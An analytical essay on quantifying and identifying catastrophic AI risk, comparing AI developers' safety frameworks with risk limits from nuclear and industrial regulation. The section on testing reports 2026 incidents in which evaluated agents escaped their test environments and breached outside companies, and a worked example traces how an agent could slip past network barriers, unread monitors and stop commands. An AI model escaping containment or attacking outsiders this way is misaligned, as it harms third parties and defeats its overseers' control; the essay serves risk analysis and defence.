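In version 1.0, Anthropic used "unlikely" both for the theft of an ASL-3 model by criminals and for the model's survival on its own. Campos objected that the word could mean 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, which would make for different policies.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a government decides that society will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe per year, and that five developers share this equally. Each developer then gets 1 in 50,000. One of them says that a catastrophe from its model is unlikely, and by this it means 1 in 100 per year:

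1/100 ÷ 1/50,000 = 500

The developer exceeds its share by a factor of 500. If it had meant 1 in 10, the factor would be 5,000, and at 1 in 1,000 it would still be 50.

This is a little unfair to Anthropic, which used the word for steps towards a catastrophe, not the catastrophe itself. Suppose instead that thieves have a 1 in 100 chance per year of stealing the weights, and that one theft in 50 leads to a catastrophe. The risk from theft is then 1 in 5,000 per year, still ten times the developer's share. Theft should also not use up the whole share. In 1985, the NRC's advisers supported a principle that a single issue should account for no more than about 10% of a limit, which would leave 1 in 500,000 per year for theft.

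### A proposal to borrow limits from other industries

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made the most specific early proposal for numerical limits in March 2024. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared Anthropic's policy with UK government guidance from October 2023, which asked companies to describe risk thresholds and make them usable in practice. They called the policy a commendable first step and especially praised Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready, which they thought other companies should copy. But they found the policy's thresholds too vague for different experts to agree on whether a model had crossed one.

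They looked for a replacement in societal risk, other industries' term for the risk of a single event that kills many people. They relied on a 2016 survey of limits used by various countries and industries. For events with 1,000 or more deaths, which they took as Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe, the maximum tolerable frequency ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year. HSE set the loosest limit in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter, though the International Maritime Organization still uses the old figure for some purposes. The Czech Republic applies the strictest limit to hazardous facilities, many of which may be unable to meet it. Regulators usually set the level of broadly acceptable risk 100 times lower than the maximum tolerable level.

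Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively suggested that a company set its ASL-4 threshold within the maximum range and its ASL-3 threshold 100 times lower. A company that chose 1 in 10,000 for ASL-4 would start ASL-3 at 1 in a million. This roughly reproduces HSE's bands. A model below ASL-3 poses a broadly acceptable risk, and a model that reaches ASL-4 poses more than the maximum risk unless the company adds safeguards.

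The thresholds apply to a model's risk before safeguards. If that risk exceeds 1 in 10,000 per year, the model counts as ASL-4, however well the company protects it. This makes sense for deciding which safeguards a model needs, since a company shouldn't be able to avoid the ASL-4 measures by pointing to measures it already has. But the thresholds don't limit the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. In other industries, the maximum usually applies to a plant with its safety systems working. Under the proposal, companies would add safeguards until the risk falls below a target set in advance. This partly fills the gap, but the proposal gives no separate figure for the target.

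The limit should be lower for larger catastrophes. Safety engineers often draw this as an F-N curve, a graph with the number of deaths on one axis and the highest tolerable frequency on the other. HSE's criterion of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years gives one point on such a curve. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that kills 1,000 people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years, one that kills 10,000 no more than once in a million years, and one that kills a million no more than once in 100 million years.

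Anderson-Samways and colleagues also wanted limits on absolute risk. In its tentative description of ASL-4, Anthropic had suggested a threshold at which AI becomes the primary source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. They interpreted this as the point where the risk from AI equals the risk from everything else. Research they cite puts the yearly chance of a bioweapons disaster with more than 1,000 deaths above 1%, even without help from AI. A model could therefore add a 1% yearly risk before reaching ASL-4, 100 times the loosest limit in the survey.

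A relative threshold also changes with the background risk. If advances in biotechnology pushed the other risks up to 10% per year, AI would have to become ten times as dangerous before it triggered ASL-4. If governments got better at preventing ordinary bioterrorism, a model could trigger ASL-4 without becoming any more dangerous. A company could also choose whichever estimate of the background risk suited it best, which is another good reason to avoid relative thresholds.

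Under the proposal, companies should also set separate limits for different kinds of misuse, such as biological and cyber attacks, because each calls for different safeguards. They should add thresholds in words for risks that are difficult to quantify. They should tell the relevant government agencies when a model crosses a threshold. They should also have outsiders verify all test results from ASL-3 onwards, whereas Anthropic had suggested outside checks only for ASL-4.

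The borrowed figures are an imperfect guide to setting a limit. The loosest maximum is a million times the strictest, so a company could cite a precedent for almost any figure. At the strict end, ASL-3 would begin at one in a trillion per year, and it is hard to imagine evidence showing that a model was below that. Many of these limits also apply to a single hazardous site, while millions of people may use the same AI model. Anderson-Samways and colleagues described their figures as very early recommendations and wanted a government or industry body to set a common standard eventually.

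### Objections to a company's own limit

The people who might die in an AI catastrophe have not authorised any company to decide how much risk is acceptable. According to the *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, the UK Parliament defines the public attitude to major hazards in the process industries and empowers the Health and Safety Executive to regulate them. Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly decide what risk is acceptable and companies have to show that they meet the standard. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that companies should not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in their memo *Risk Tiers*, call this choice an important political question that companies are answering because regulators have not.

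This is a strong argument for having governments set the limit, but a weak one for a company to keep quiet in the meantime, because the company accepts some level of risk every time it releases a model. If it publishes that level, other people can at least object to it. There is also a precedent for industry proposals in nuclear power, where the Atomic Industrial Forum, the Electric Power Research Institute and the General Atomic Company all proposed their own safety goals while the NRC was working towards an official policy. Caputo and colleagues suggest finding out what risk the public would accept by surveying the people affected, or by inferring it from the risks they already take.

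Another objection is that a limit on harm leaves out benefits. A model that speeds up medical research might save far more lives than it endangers, but a fixed limit could still forbid it. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it had weighed the risks and benefits of developing frontier models when it designed its safeguards. Caputo and colleagues agree that benefits could sometimes justify an increase in risk, but think nobody can yet measure the benefits well enough to compare them with the risks.

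Regulators consider benefits, mostly when they choose a limit. The NRC's goals include a comparison with the risks of other ways of generating electricity, and HSE considers costs and benefits throughout its middle region. Above the upper boundary, HSE leaves out costs and benefits to protect individuals, who may bear a risk while someone else gets the benefit. This reasoning applies to AI, since a company earns money from a model even if strangers bear much of the risk. Anthropic may well have weighed risks and benefits honestly, but it gave no figures for either, so readers can't check the result.

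The objection about rivals is harder to answer, because if one developer stops at its limit and another continues, the total risk may hardly fall. Anderson-Samways and colleagues concede that strict thresholds at one company may be of little use unless its competitors adopt them too. The risks that companies accept also add up. If five companies each accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, they may together expose society to a risk of about 1 in 2,000 per year, even if each stays within its limit.

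Dividing a total between the companies would solve this, but someone has to set the total and assign the shares. When a sixth company enters, every existing share has to shrink from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 60,000, and no company can require that of the others. Caputo and colleagues note that society accepts the risk from all developers together, while most discussion concerns the practices of individual companies. They want standard methods so that governments can see how much each company and system contributes to the total. One company's published limit would help with this but couldn't control the total. Companies have handled exceptions, such as exceeding their own limit because a rival is less careful, in very different ways.

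All of this assumes that somebody can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with a limit, which many people in AI dispute.

### From "intolerable" to "acceptable"

Companies moved closer to the language of risk management at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The thresholds apply to residual risk, as Campos had wanted, and "intolerable" is close to the name of HSE's top region. But the companies did not have to state the thresholds as likelihoods, and Newman and colleagues observe that the industry has largely used capability thresholds.

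The companies had also agreed to set their thresholds with input from trusted actors. Newman and colleagues doubted in 2025 that outsiders had enough influence. They welcomed Google's disclosure that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, but found it chilling that Google alone had decided where to set the threshold, whether a model had crossed it, and what to do next.

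In October 2024, Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 2.0, which it described as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". It also promised acceptable levels of risk in several other places, including for the period when a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that are not yet ready. The change is important because the company was now making a promise about risk. But it gave no figure for an acceptable level and did not describe one in words that an outsider could apply.

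Anthropic's definition is close to circular. A capability threshold marks the point where risk would increase meaningfully under the existing safeguards, and the required safeguards are those meant to bring the risk back to an acceptable level. Readers can only infer that Anthropic accepts whatever risk remains with those safeguards in place. Anthropic also promised to make a compelling case that it had not overlooked any threat that represents "a substantial amount of risk", but it did not say how much risk would be substantial.

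OpenAI defined severity more precisely but took a similar approach to likelihood. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs into hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic used almost the same scale to define a catastrophe in 2023. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but does not specify what probability would be low enough.

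The European Union went further by asking companies to explain how they decide what level of risk is acceptable. Its AI Act places binding duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Developers can choose to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, as a way to show that they comply.

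The code's safety and security chapter requires a developer to set and justify acceptance criteria for each systemic risk it identifies. These are usually a series of risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one above what the model has reached. The developer must also allow a safety margin and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. This closely resembles the risk evaluation step in ISO 31000, which the 2023 policies had largely skipped.

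The criteria still don't have to include a probability. The code asks developers to define their tiers by a model's capabilities and lets them add estimates of risk. Developers also propose their own criteria, although the Commission can question them. Caputo and colleagues, who wrote while the code was a draft, recommended tiers that combine the likelihood and severity of harm wherever estimates are possible. For risks such as loss of control, where the possible outcomes vary too widely, they recommended carefully chosen scenarios. A company following their approach might accept a 1% chance of serious harm but not a 5% chance. They gave these percentages only as an illustration, and a real limit for thousands of deaths would presumably have to be far lower.

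As of October 2026, no major AI developer is known to have published a limit on the yearly likelihood of a catastrophe from its models.

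## Identifying the risks

A company can only measure the risks on its list, and it counts all others as zero when it calculates a total. The bakery owner cut the risk from her tongs to 0.005 severe reactions a year, or one every two hundred years. Suppose the new assistant, who guesses when customers ask about nuts, causes another 0.02 a year. If the owner never lists the assistant, she will still calculate one reaction every two hundred years, but the true rate is 0.025 a year, or one every forty years. That is well over her limit of one in a hundred years, and she would not discover this by working more carefully on the tongs.

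ISO 31000 puts risk identification before risk analysis. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Campos wanted developers to use systematic methods to identify as close to every risk as possible. He pointed to methods in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a July 2023 review by Koessler and Schuett of how finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories assess risk. Koessler and Schuett found more than 100 techniques and chose ten for companies that want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They expected the ten to be obvious to risk managers in other industries, but not enough on their own for AI.

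Koessler and Schuett wanted companies to search for risks without a particular model in mind, and then again for each model before training it and before releasing it. They cite a survey of 51 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society, in which 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment and 94% agreed that they should do so before training.

### Four techniques on one example

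Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can break into computers. It runs the model inside a network of practice machines as an agent, meaning the model acts on a computer by itself over many steps. The developer asks what could go wrong during the test.

Scenario analysis works forward from the present. The team picks a few driving forces and combines them in every consistent way. One force could be whether the agent works alone or alongside many copies, and another whether the network is sealed or has a connection for downloading software. For each of the four resulting scenarios, the team writes a short story and looks for the harm in it. In the story with many agents and a connection, one agent finds a way out and tells the others. The team can then prepare an emergency plan. Koessler and Schuett list a model "escaping" onto the internet among the worst cases companies could work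 through this way. They also warn that there is little evidence that such scenarios come true, and that the technique gives no guidance on choosing the forces.

A cause-and-effect diagram, or fishbone diagram, works backward from an undesired event to its possible causes. The team writes the event at the head of the fish, here "the agent attacks an outside company", and draws a bone for each category of cause, such as the model, the staff and the test procedure. Along each bone, the team keeps asking "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. The agent might reach the outside company through the download connection, which exists because the task needs extra software, and the attack might continue because nobody reads the logs at night. The diagram is quick to draw, but it is poorly suited to feedback loops, and the team will miss any cause whose category it forgot.

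Failure mode and effects analysis goes through a system part by part. For each part, the team asks how it could fail and what would follow:

| Part of the test | How it could fail | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Network barrier | A permitted connection leads further than its designers thought | The agent reaches outside machines |
| Instructions | They name a goal but no limits | The agent treats outside machines as part of the exercise |
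| Monitoring | It records only the final score | Staff learn of an attack after it has ended |
| Stop command | It ends one agent but not its copies | The attack continues |

Many versions then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to set priorities. A barrier failure scored 9, 2 and 8 would get 9 × 2 × 8 = 144. Koessler and Schuett did not include this technique among their ten. Engineers developed it for hardware, and a worksheet that examines one part at a time may be too simple for accidents in which several things interact.

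System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) deals with those accidents. It assumes that harm can occur even if no part breaks, because the people and machines that are supposed to control a process act on a wrong picture of it. The team works through these steps:

1. It draws a boundary around the system, here the agent, the test network and the staff, and lists the losses to avoid, such as damage to an outside company.
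2. It lists the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to a loss. One is that the agent can send commands to a machine outside the network. The matching constraint is that it must not be able to.
3. It maps who controls what. A supervisor can stop the run and learns about it from a monitor.
4. It looks for unsafe control actions. The supervisor might fail to stop the run, stop it when that causes harm, stop it too late, or restrict the agent's access for too short a time.
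5. It asks why each could happen. The monitor might show an unfamiliar address, which the supervisor takes for a practice machine.

In this last case the monitor works, the stop command works and the supervisor follows the rules, so a search for broken parts would find nothing. Koessler and Schuett class STPA as risk analysis because it examines controls, but it also finds causes that nobody had listed. Its inventors claim it finds more causes than other techniques, though other specialists think it may only find different ones. STPA takes a long time to learn and apply, so Koessler and Schuett suggest starting with a simpler technique and keeping STPA for complex problems.

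Koessler and Schuett recommend classifications of risk more strongly than any of these four techniques, because an empty box in a classification can reveal a gap. For example, researchers at Google DeepMind sorted published accounts of AI accidents by technical cause and by path to catastrophe. Two boxes stayed empty, both for accidents in which several AI systems interact. No classification is complete, so Koessler and Schuett advise companies to keep at least two for catastrophic risks and to review them every three or six months.

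### What Anthropic searched for in 2023

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that its understanding suggested "at least two" general sources of catastrophic risk, misuse and autonomous replication, and that it would probably revise them. It did not expect its tests to be comprehensive. It chose the sources that it thought were most likely to arise first and for which it expected to be able to design reasonable tests.

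Within misuse, Anthropic planned to work in the order a risk manager would recommend. It would first describe each threat by attacker, goal, method, target, likelihood and consequences. It would then identify which model abilities would make those attacks much more likely, and only then design tests for those abilities. Campos's charge that the policy tests only for dangers already in mind is therefore a little harsh on this part. But Anthropic applied the procedure only to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and to cyberattacks. It described no similar search for sources of catastrophe beyond the two it had named.

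Campos also thought that the policies missed the risk from capabilities that interact. A model that is mediocre at both finding software flaws and working unsupervised might still do serious damage because it can keep trying for days. Anthropic's autonomy tasks do combine several skills. The company also warned that the abilities of many models working together could be hard to predict, though it raised this problem only for ASL-4. Koessler and Schuett had suggested a remedy, causal mapping, in which a group writes each dangerous capability on a board and draws arrows to show which ones strengthen others. Companies could then test the combinations that matter most.

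Anthropic had a fair reason for its narrow choice. Good tests take months of work with specialists, and a company that waited for a full list of risks before building any tests would have no warning system in the meantime. But this only justifies building some tests before others, since a company can list fifty risks and build tests for two of them. A company also can't know which risks will arrive first without comparing them with others, and Anthropic did not publish the others.

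The second condition, that a reasonable test must be possible, is harder to defend. A risk is no smaller when nobody knows how to test for it, and a company that lists only the risks it can test for will leave out the ones it understands least. It could list them anyway and use other safeguards, such as limits on what the model may connect to.

### Lists and procedures after 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published in December, went further. It set out four categories to track, but called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive". OpenAI promised to look continuously for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet recognised, by following new research and watching for misuse of its models. It described the four categories as the smallest set of tripwires that would cover every catastrophe it could reasonably envision. This is a stronger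 claim of coverage than Anthropic made, but it extends only to the catastrophes OpenAI had envisioned.

OpenAI acknowledged that the categories were likely to interact and said it had separated them partly for convenience. Its commitments took effect when the risk in any one category rose, so a model that scored "medium" in all four could be released even if the combination was more dangerous than any single score suggested.

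In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI said that people sitting in a room will never think of some unknown unknowns, and that the company learns of them by releasing models carefully and watching what people do. Users are surely inventive, but this method exposes the public to the risk while the company learns, and it cannot find a danger that arises before release.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (SaferAI, 2025) proposes that companies keep looking for risks during development. A company would model its risks before the final training run, then use open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack the AI model without a fixed list of dangers, to look for risk factors that the risk modeling missed.

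In April 2025, OpenAI announced "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas of capability instead of four categories of risk. To qualify, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing technology allows, and either too sudden to stop or impossible to undo. Readers can see from these tests why a risk is on the list, which they mostly could not from the 2023 texts. However, someone has to suggest a risk before OpenAI can apply the tests. Requiring risks to be measurable also repeats the weakness in Anthropic's second condition. OpenAI partly made up for this with a second list, called research categories, for capabilities that might cause severe harm but did not yet pass all five tests. One was long-range autonomy, the ability to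 work independently for long periods.

The risks a framework covers depend heavily on who writes it, as the treatment of persuasion shows. OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023 and dropped it from its framework in 2025. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework and announced that its assessments would include systematic risk identification. By then, the EU's Code of Practice had made harmful manipulation one of four risks that every signatory must assess.

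The code combines a fixed list of risks with a procedure for finding others. A developer first compiles the risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using what it knows about this model and similar ones. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk, including the tools the model can use and how closely people oversee it, and decides which risks are systemic. It then adds any of the four mandatory risks that are missing and writes scenarios for every risk on the final list. A company therefore cannot drop a mandatory risk because it is inconvenient, and it must also look for others, though how hard it looks is still largely its own decision.

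On 28 May, OpenAI brought manipulation back in a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "structured processes" for identifying risks and lists the company's own research, outside experts, industry bodies and governments as sources of information. It does not name a technique for identifying risks, such as those Koessler and Schuett reviewed.

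| Document | Named categories | How it provides for other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Misuse; autonomy and replication | Revision as understanding develops |
| OpenAI, Beta (2023) | Cybersecurity; CBRN; persuasion; model autonomy | Continuous search for unknown unknowns |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Five tests for each candidate; research categories |
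| EU Code of Practice (2025) | CBRN; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control | A required search, with scenarios |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research; misalignment | Systematic identification within each assessment |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Internal research and outside advice |

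The categories have hardly widened since 2023. Most of the change is in the right-hand column, where companies now say more about how they would find risks not on the list.

### Testing as a source of harm

During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the model involved was unreleased and that other leading developers' models have escaped their safeguards during testing. Anthropic was one of these developers. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July and traced them to misconfigured evaluations. In both companies' cases, tests meant to identify dangers harmed outsiders who had no part in them.

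OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework two months before the July attack. Its definition of systemic risk covers severe harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and testing is presumably part of development. Loss of control, one of the framework's four categories, includes a model that evades its developer's controls. The framework could therefore be read to cover the attack. But in the sections on identifying and analysing risks, OpenAI describes evaluations as a way to measure danger and doesn't name them as a possible cause of harm to third parties. The process described there applies to models that OpenAI has released, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. This wording suggests that OpenAI had not identified testing as a separate source of risk, though its staff may well have discussed the danger without publishing it.

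In version 1.0 of its policy, published in 2023, Anthropic gave a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use" as an example of a containment risk. For ASL-3 models, it promised to monitor internal use, including red-teaming, for unexpected attempts to act in the real world. Yet its sample tests carried some risk for outsiders. All five gave the model a computer connected to the internet. One task required the model to use a real, misspelt web address, so a customer who mistyped the correct address during the test could have had an access key recorded. Another task involved a worm. Its prompt included an instruction not to spread the worm beyond the test network, but the published description mentions no technical barrier. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and may have planned further precautions, but it did not list harm to outsiders among the things its evaluators should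 check.

Koessler and Schuett published the right questions three years before the July attack. They recommended that companies do a risk assessment before running evaluations, and suggested using a fishbone diagram to find out how a model might exploit an evaluation. They asked whether there were times when no one was checking what the model was doing. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. Koessler and Schuett did underestimate the problem when they set aside job hazard analysis, which breaks a task into small steps and looks for the danger in each. They did so partly because they assumed that safety was "already paramount" when people design evaluations.

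The incident also revived Campos's point about combinations. By 2026, OpenAI's framework had a rule for one dangerous pair, requiring extra safeguards against misaligned models when a high level of cyber capability occurred together with long-range autonomy. In February, OpenAI argued that GPT-5.3-Codex did not trigger the rule because the model had not shown long-range autonomy. The agents in the July attack reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to meet the condition, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Although the rule covered long-range autonomy, OpenAI had kept it on the research list, among the capabilities that did not yet pass its tests for tracking.

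A search for catastrophic risks should include the route by which an agent can leave a test and break into a company, even if its first use does limited damage, because the agent might reach a hospital or a power grid the same way. OpenAI could reply that its frameworks are about much larger disasters. The 2026 document's example of severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and a break-in at one company would normally fall far below that. Campos answered this kind of reply in 2023 by quoting the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights, and Feynman argued that surviving those flights did not guarantee that the next one would be safe.

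OpenAI then tightened the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. It also required a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which uses roughly 20% more computing power. In August it was still rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

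## The argument over whether AI risks can be quantified

A developer that has identified a danger needs to know how likely it is before comparing the risk with a limit. The most serious reply to Campos is that nobody can work out that likelihood for AI. A company can test whether a model writes a working computer worm, but it can only guess the yearly chance that such a model causes a catastrophe. On this view, a policy should depend on the results of such tests.

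### Who made the argument

Explicit versions of this reply are hard to find in 2023. The people who answered Campos that autumn wrote mostly about regulation, and one of them, Christiano, even estimated the probability that Anthropic's warning would come in time. In a forum version of its page, *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, ARC Evals wrote that it wanted to advance the science of model evaluations so that companies could apply the policies reliably. This shows that the group expected the evidence to come from evaluations, but it isn't an argument against estimating likelihoods.

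The fullest early statement was *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, published in June 2024 by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung. They considered risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds but much harder to apply reliably. All three worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation rather than an AI developer, and one disclosed that their spouse held equity in an AI company.

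Developers made a short version of the argument through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in May 2025, nineteen months after Campos's post. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes capability thresholds as a less direct measure of risk than risk thresholds, but easier to measure.

### Reasons to distrust the numbers

No AI model has yet caused thousands of deaths, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate. The lack of such a disaster so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If an event has not happened in n years, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its yearly rate is below 3/n. Showing in this way that a risk is under 1 in 10,000 per year would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe. As Koessler and colleagues point out, estimates must therefore come mostly from modelling and expert judgement, which are less reliable. They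 suggest collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, and the break-ins of 2026 are data of this kind.

Unlike faulty equipment, attackers also adapt. A terrorist group that gets no help from one model can try another. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps in an attack can mislead, because a group that gets past the first step is probably more capable than average and so more likely to get past the next. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack. Capability thresholds don't avoid these difficulties, because after a test shows that a model would help an attacker, the company still has to judge how hard attackers will try before it can call its safeguards adequate.

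The risk also depends on society's defences. A model that helps someone spread a disease is less dangerous where hospitals detect outbreaks quickly, so estimates may need revising even when the model hasn't changed. A company that ignores such factors can overestimate or underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may set their thresholds too strictly if they consider only whether a capability could cause harm, and not how likely that harm is.

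Nobody can put an upper bound on what a model can do, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2023. A tester who fails to get dangerous help from a model may not have found the right prompt or tools, so any probability calculated from the test is uncertain. But this objection to quantifying risk applies at least as strongly to capability thresholds, because a company that relies on them has to decide directly from the test results.

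A numerical estimate can also make a risk seem better understood than it is. A risk of "1 in 40,000 per year" looks like a measurement even if it is only a guess. Estimators can instead give a range and explain where it comes from, though readers may remember only the middle figure.

Finally, a company that wants to release a model benefits from a low risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues accept that a risk threshold strengthens this incentive, since everyone can see which result permits the release. They suggest outside assessors and checks by regulators. They also suggest splitting a biological attack into stages, from having the idea to releasing the weapon, and asking different people about each. No single assessor could then control the overall estimate, although whoever combines the answers still might. A company can also manipulate a capability threshold by writing an easy test or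 setting the threshold just above its next model's capabilities.

Koessler and colleagues discuss the further objection that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its makers to foresee or answer for all the consequences. They consider this valid, but think it calls for a narrower scope. A threshold could cover single events that cause large-scale harm and leave out, for example, job losses from AI.

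### The estimate inside a capability threshold

SaferAI answered the doubts about numbers in a later post, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. It argues that a company that sets a capability threshold is also choosing a risk tolerance, knowingly or not. The post describes a typical conversation about whether the ASL-3 safeguards are good enough. One person objects that a certain kind of attack is still quite likely with these safeguards and could kill more than a million people. The other puts the likelihood at about 5% and finds this acceptable, because reducing it much further would be hard and holding back AI may be just as risky. A 5% chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 50,000 lives. By the end, the two people are disagreeing about how much risk to accept, which no test of the model can settle.

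The argument is sound, but it establishes less than SaferAI needs. A person who crosses a road has judged that a collision is unlikely without assigning it a particular probability. Similarly, a company that calls its safeguards sufficient has judged how likely harm is, but it may not have a precise figure to publish. ARC Evals' definition of a scaling policy contains such a judgement, since it refers to the capabilities that a developer can handle "safely" with its present protections. Stating the judgement as a number won't make it more accurate, but it lets other people dispute it.

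SaferAI suspects that some developers already make rough estimates but keep them private because numbers seem unserious. It gives no evidence for this. If it is true, those developers are relying on a few experts whose work nobody else can check.

The critics' other answer is that ignorance should make a developer more careful, as Campos argued when he put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose experts can't decide whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and consider both equally plausible:

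½ × 1/100 + ½ × 1/10,000 = 0.00505, or about 1 in 200

The average of the two figures is close to half the higher one, because the lower one hardly affects it. A developer that doesn't know which is right should therefore act as if the risk were much nearer the higher figure. This doesn't settle how much caution is enough. If a company had to rule out every risk it could not estimate, it could release almost nothing, and people would lose the benefits. Koessler and colleagues recommend a safety margin that grows with the size and permanence of the possible harm.

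### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers had a similar argument in the 1970s, after trying for decades to calculate the probability of a reactor accident, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In August 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that it had begun its own study, which it wanted for advice on a law about liability for nuclear accidents. Its successor as regulator, the NRC, released the final version in October 1975. It is known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report, after Norman Rasmussen, who led the study.

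Rasmussen's team used probabilistic risk assessment, which means estimating the likelihood of a rare accident by combining estimates for each step that leads to it. The team drew two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches at every safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces it back to the parts that could cause it. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building fails one time in 10. These invented figures give a large release of radioactivity once in a million years:

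1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000

The multiplication is only right if each figure is the chance of a failure given that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose two pumps each fail one time in 100, and the cooling system needs at least one of them. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. If a fire or a power cut also disables both pumps one time in 1,000, the cooling system fails about eleven times as often. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and it is easy to leave out.

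The NRC confidently announced the results in a press release that put the chance of someone living near a plant dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year. It also claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. In 1977 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, published a critique, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors*. That same year, after a complaint from the congressman Morris Udall, the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

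In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities in Rasmussen's reactor safety study were too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had given no credit for operators' improvisation during an accident, which made the estimates too high. It had also treated common cause failures poorly, which probably made the estimates too low. The reviewers were certain, however, that the study "greatly understated" its margins of error. They blamed sparse data and faulty statistics, and they were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the team had concluded. They also found the calculations so hard to follow that outsiders could hardly check them.

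Even so, Lewis and colleagues called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. Where the data were too sparse, they advised the NRC to use the diagrams to find out how accidents could develop, state the limits of its knowledge, and give only upper or lower bounds. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the chance of a core melting was far below what operating experience alone could establish.

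In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. By then the summary had circulated for more than three years. Lewis told the commissioners that it read as a public statement that reactors were safe. The NRC still supported wider use of probabilistic methods. Its staff could use them to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but not to estimate the absolute probability that part of a plant would fail, unless the data were adequate and the staff could either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious estimate.

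People in the nuclear industry defended the estimates. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on the power industry's own reviews, concluded that the average estimate was most likely 12 times too high. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, cites an industry conclusion that the margins of error were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly". Yet Science Applications, Inc. had found them too small by a factor of 13, which largely supports Lewis on his main point.

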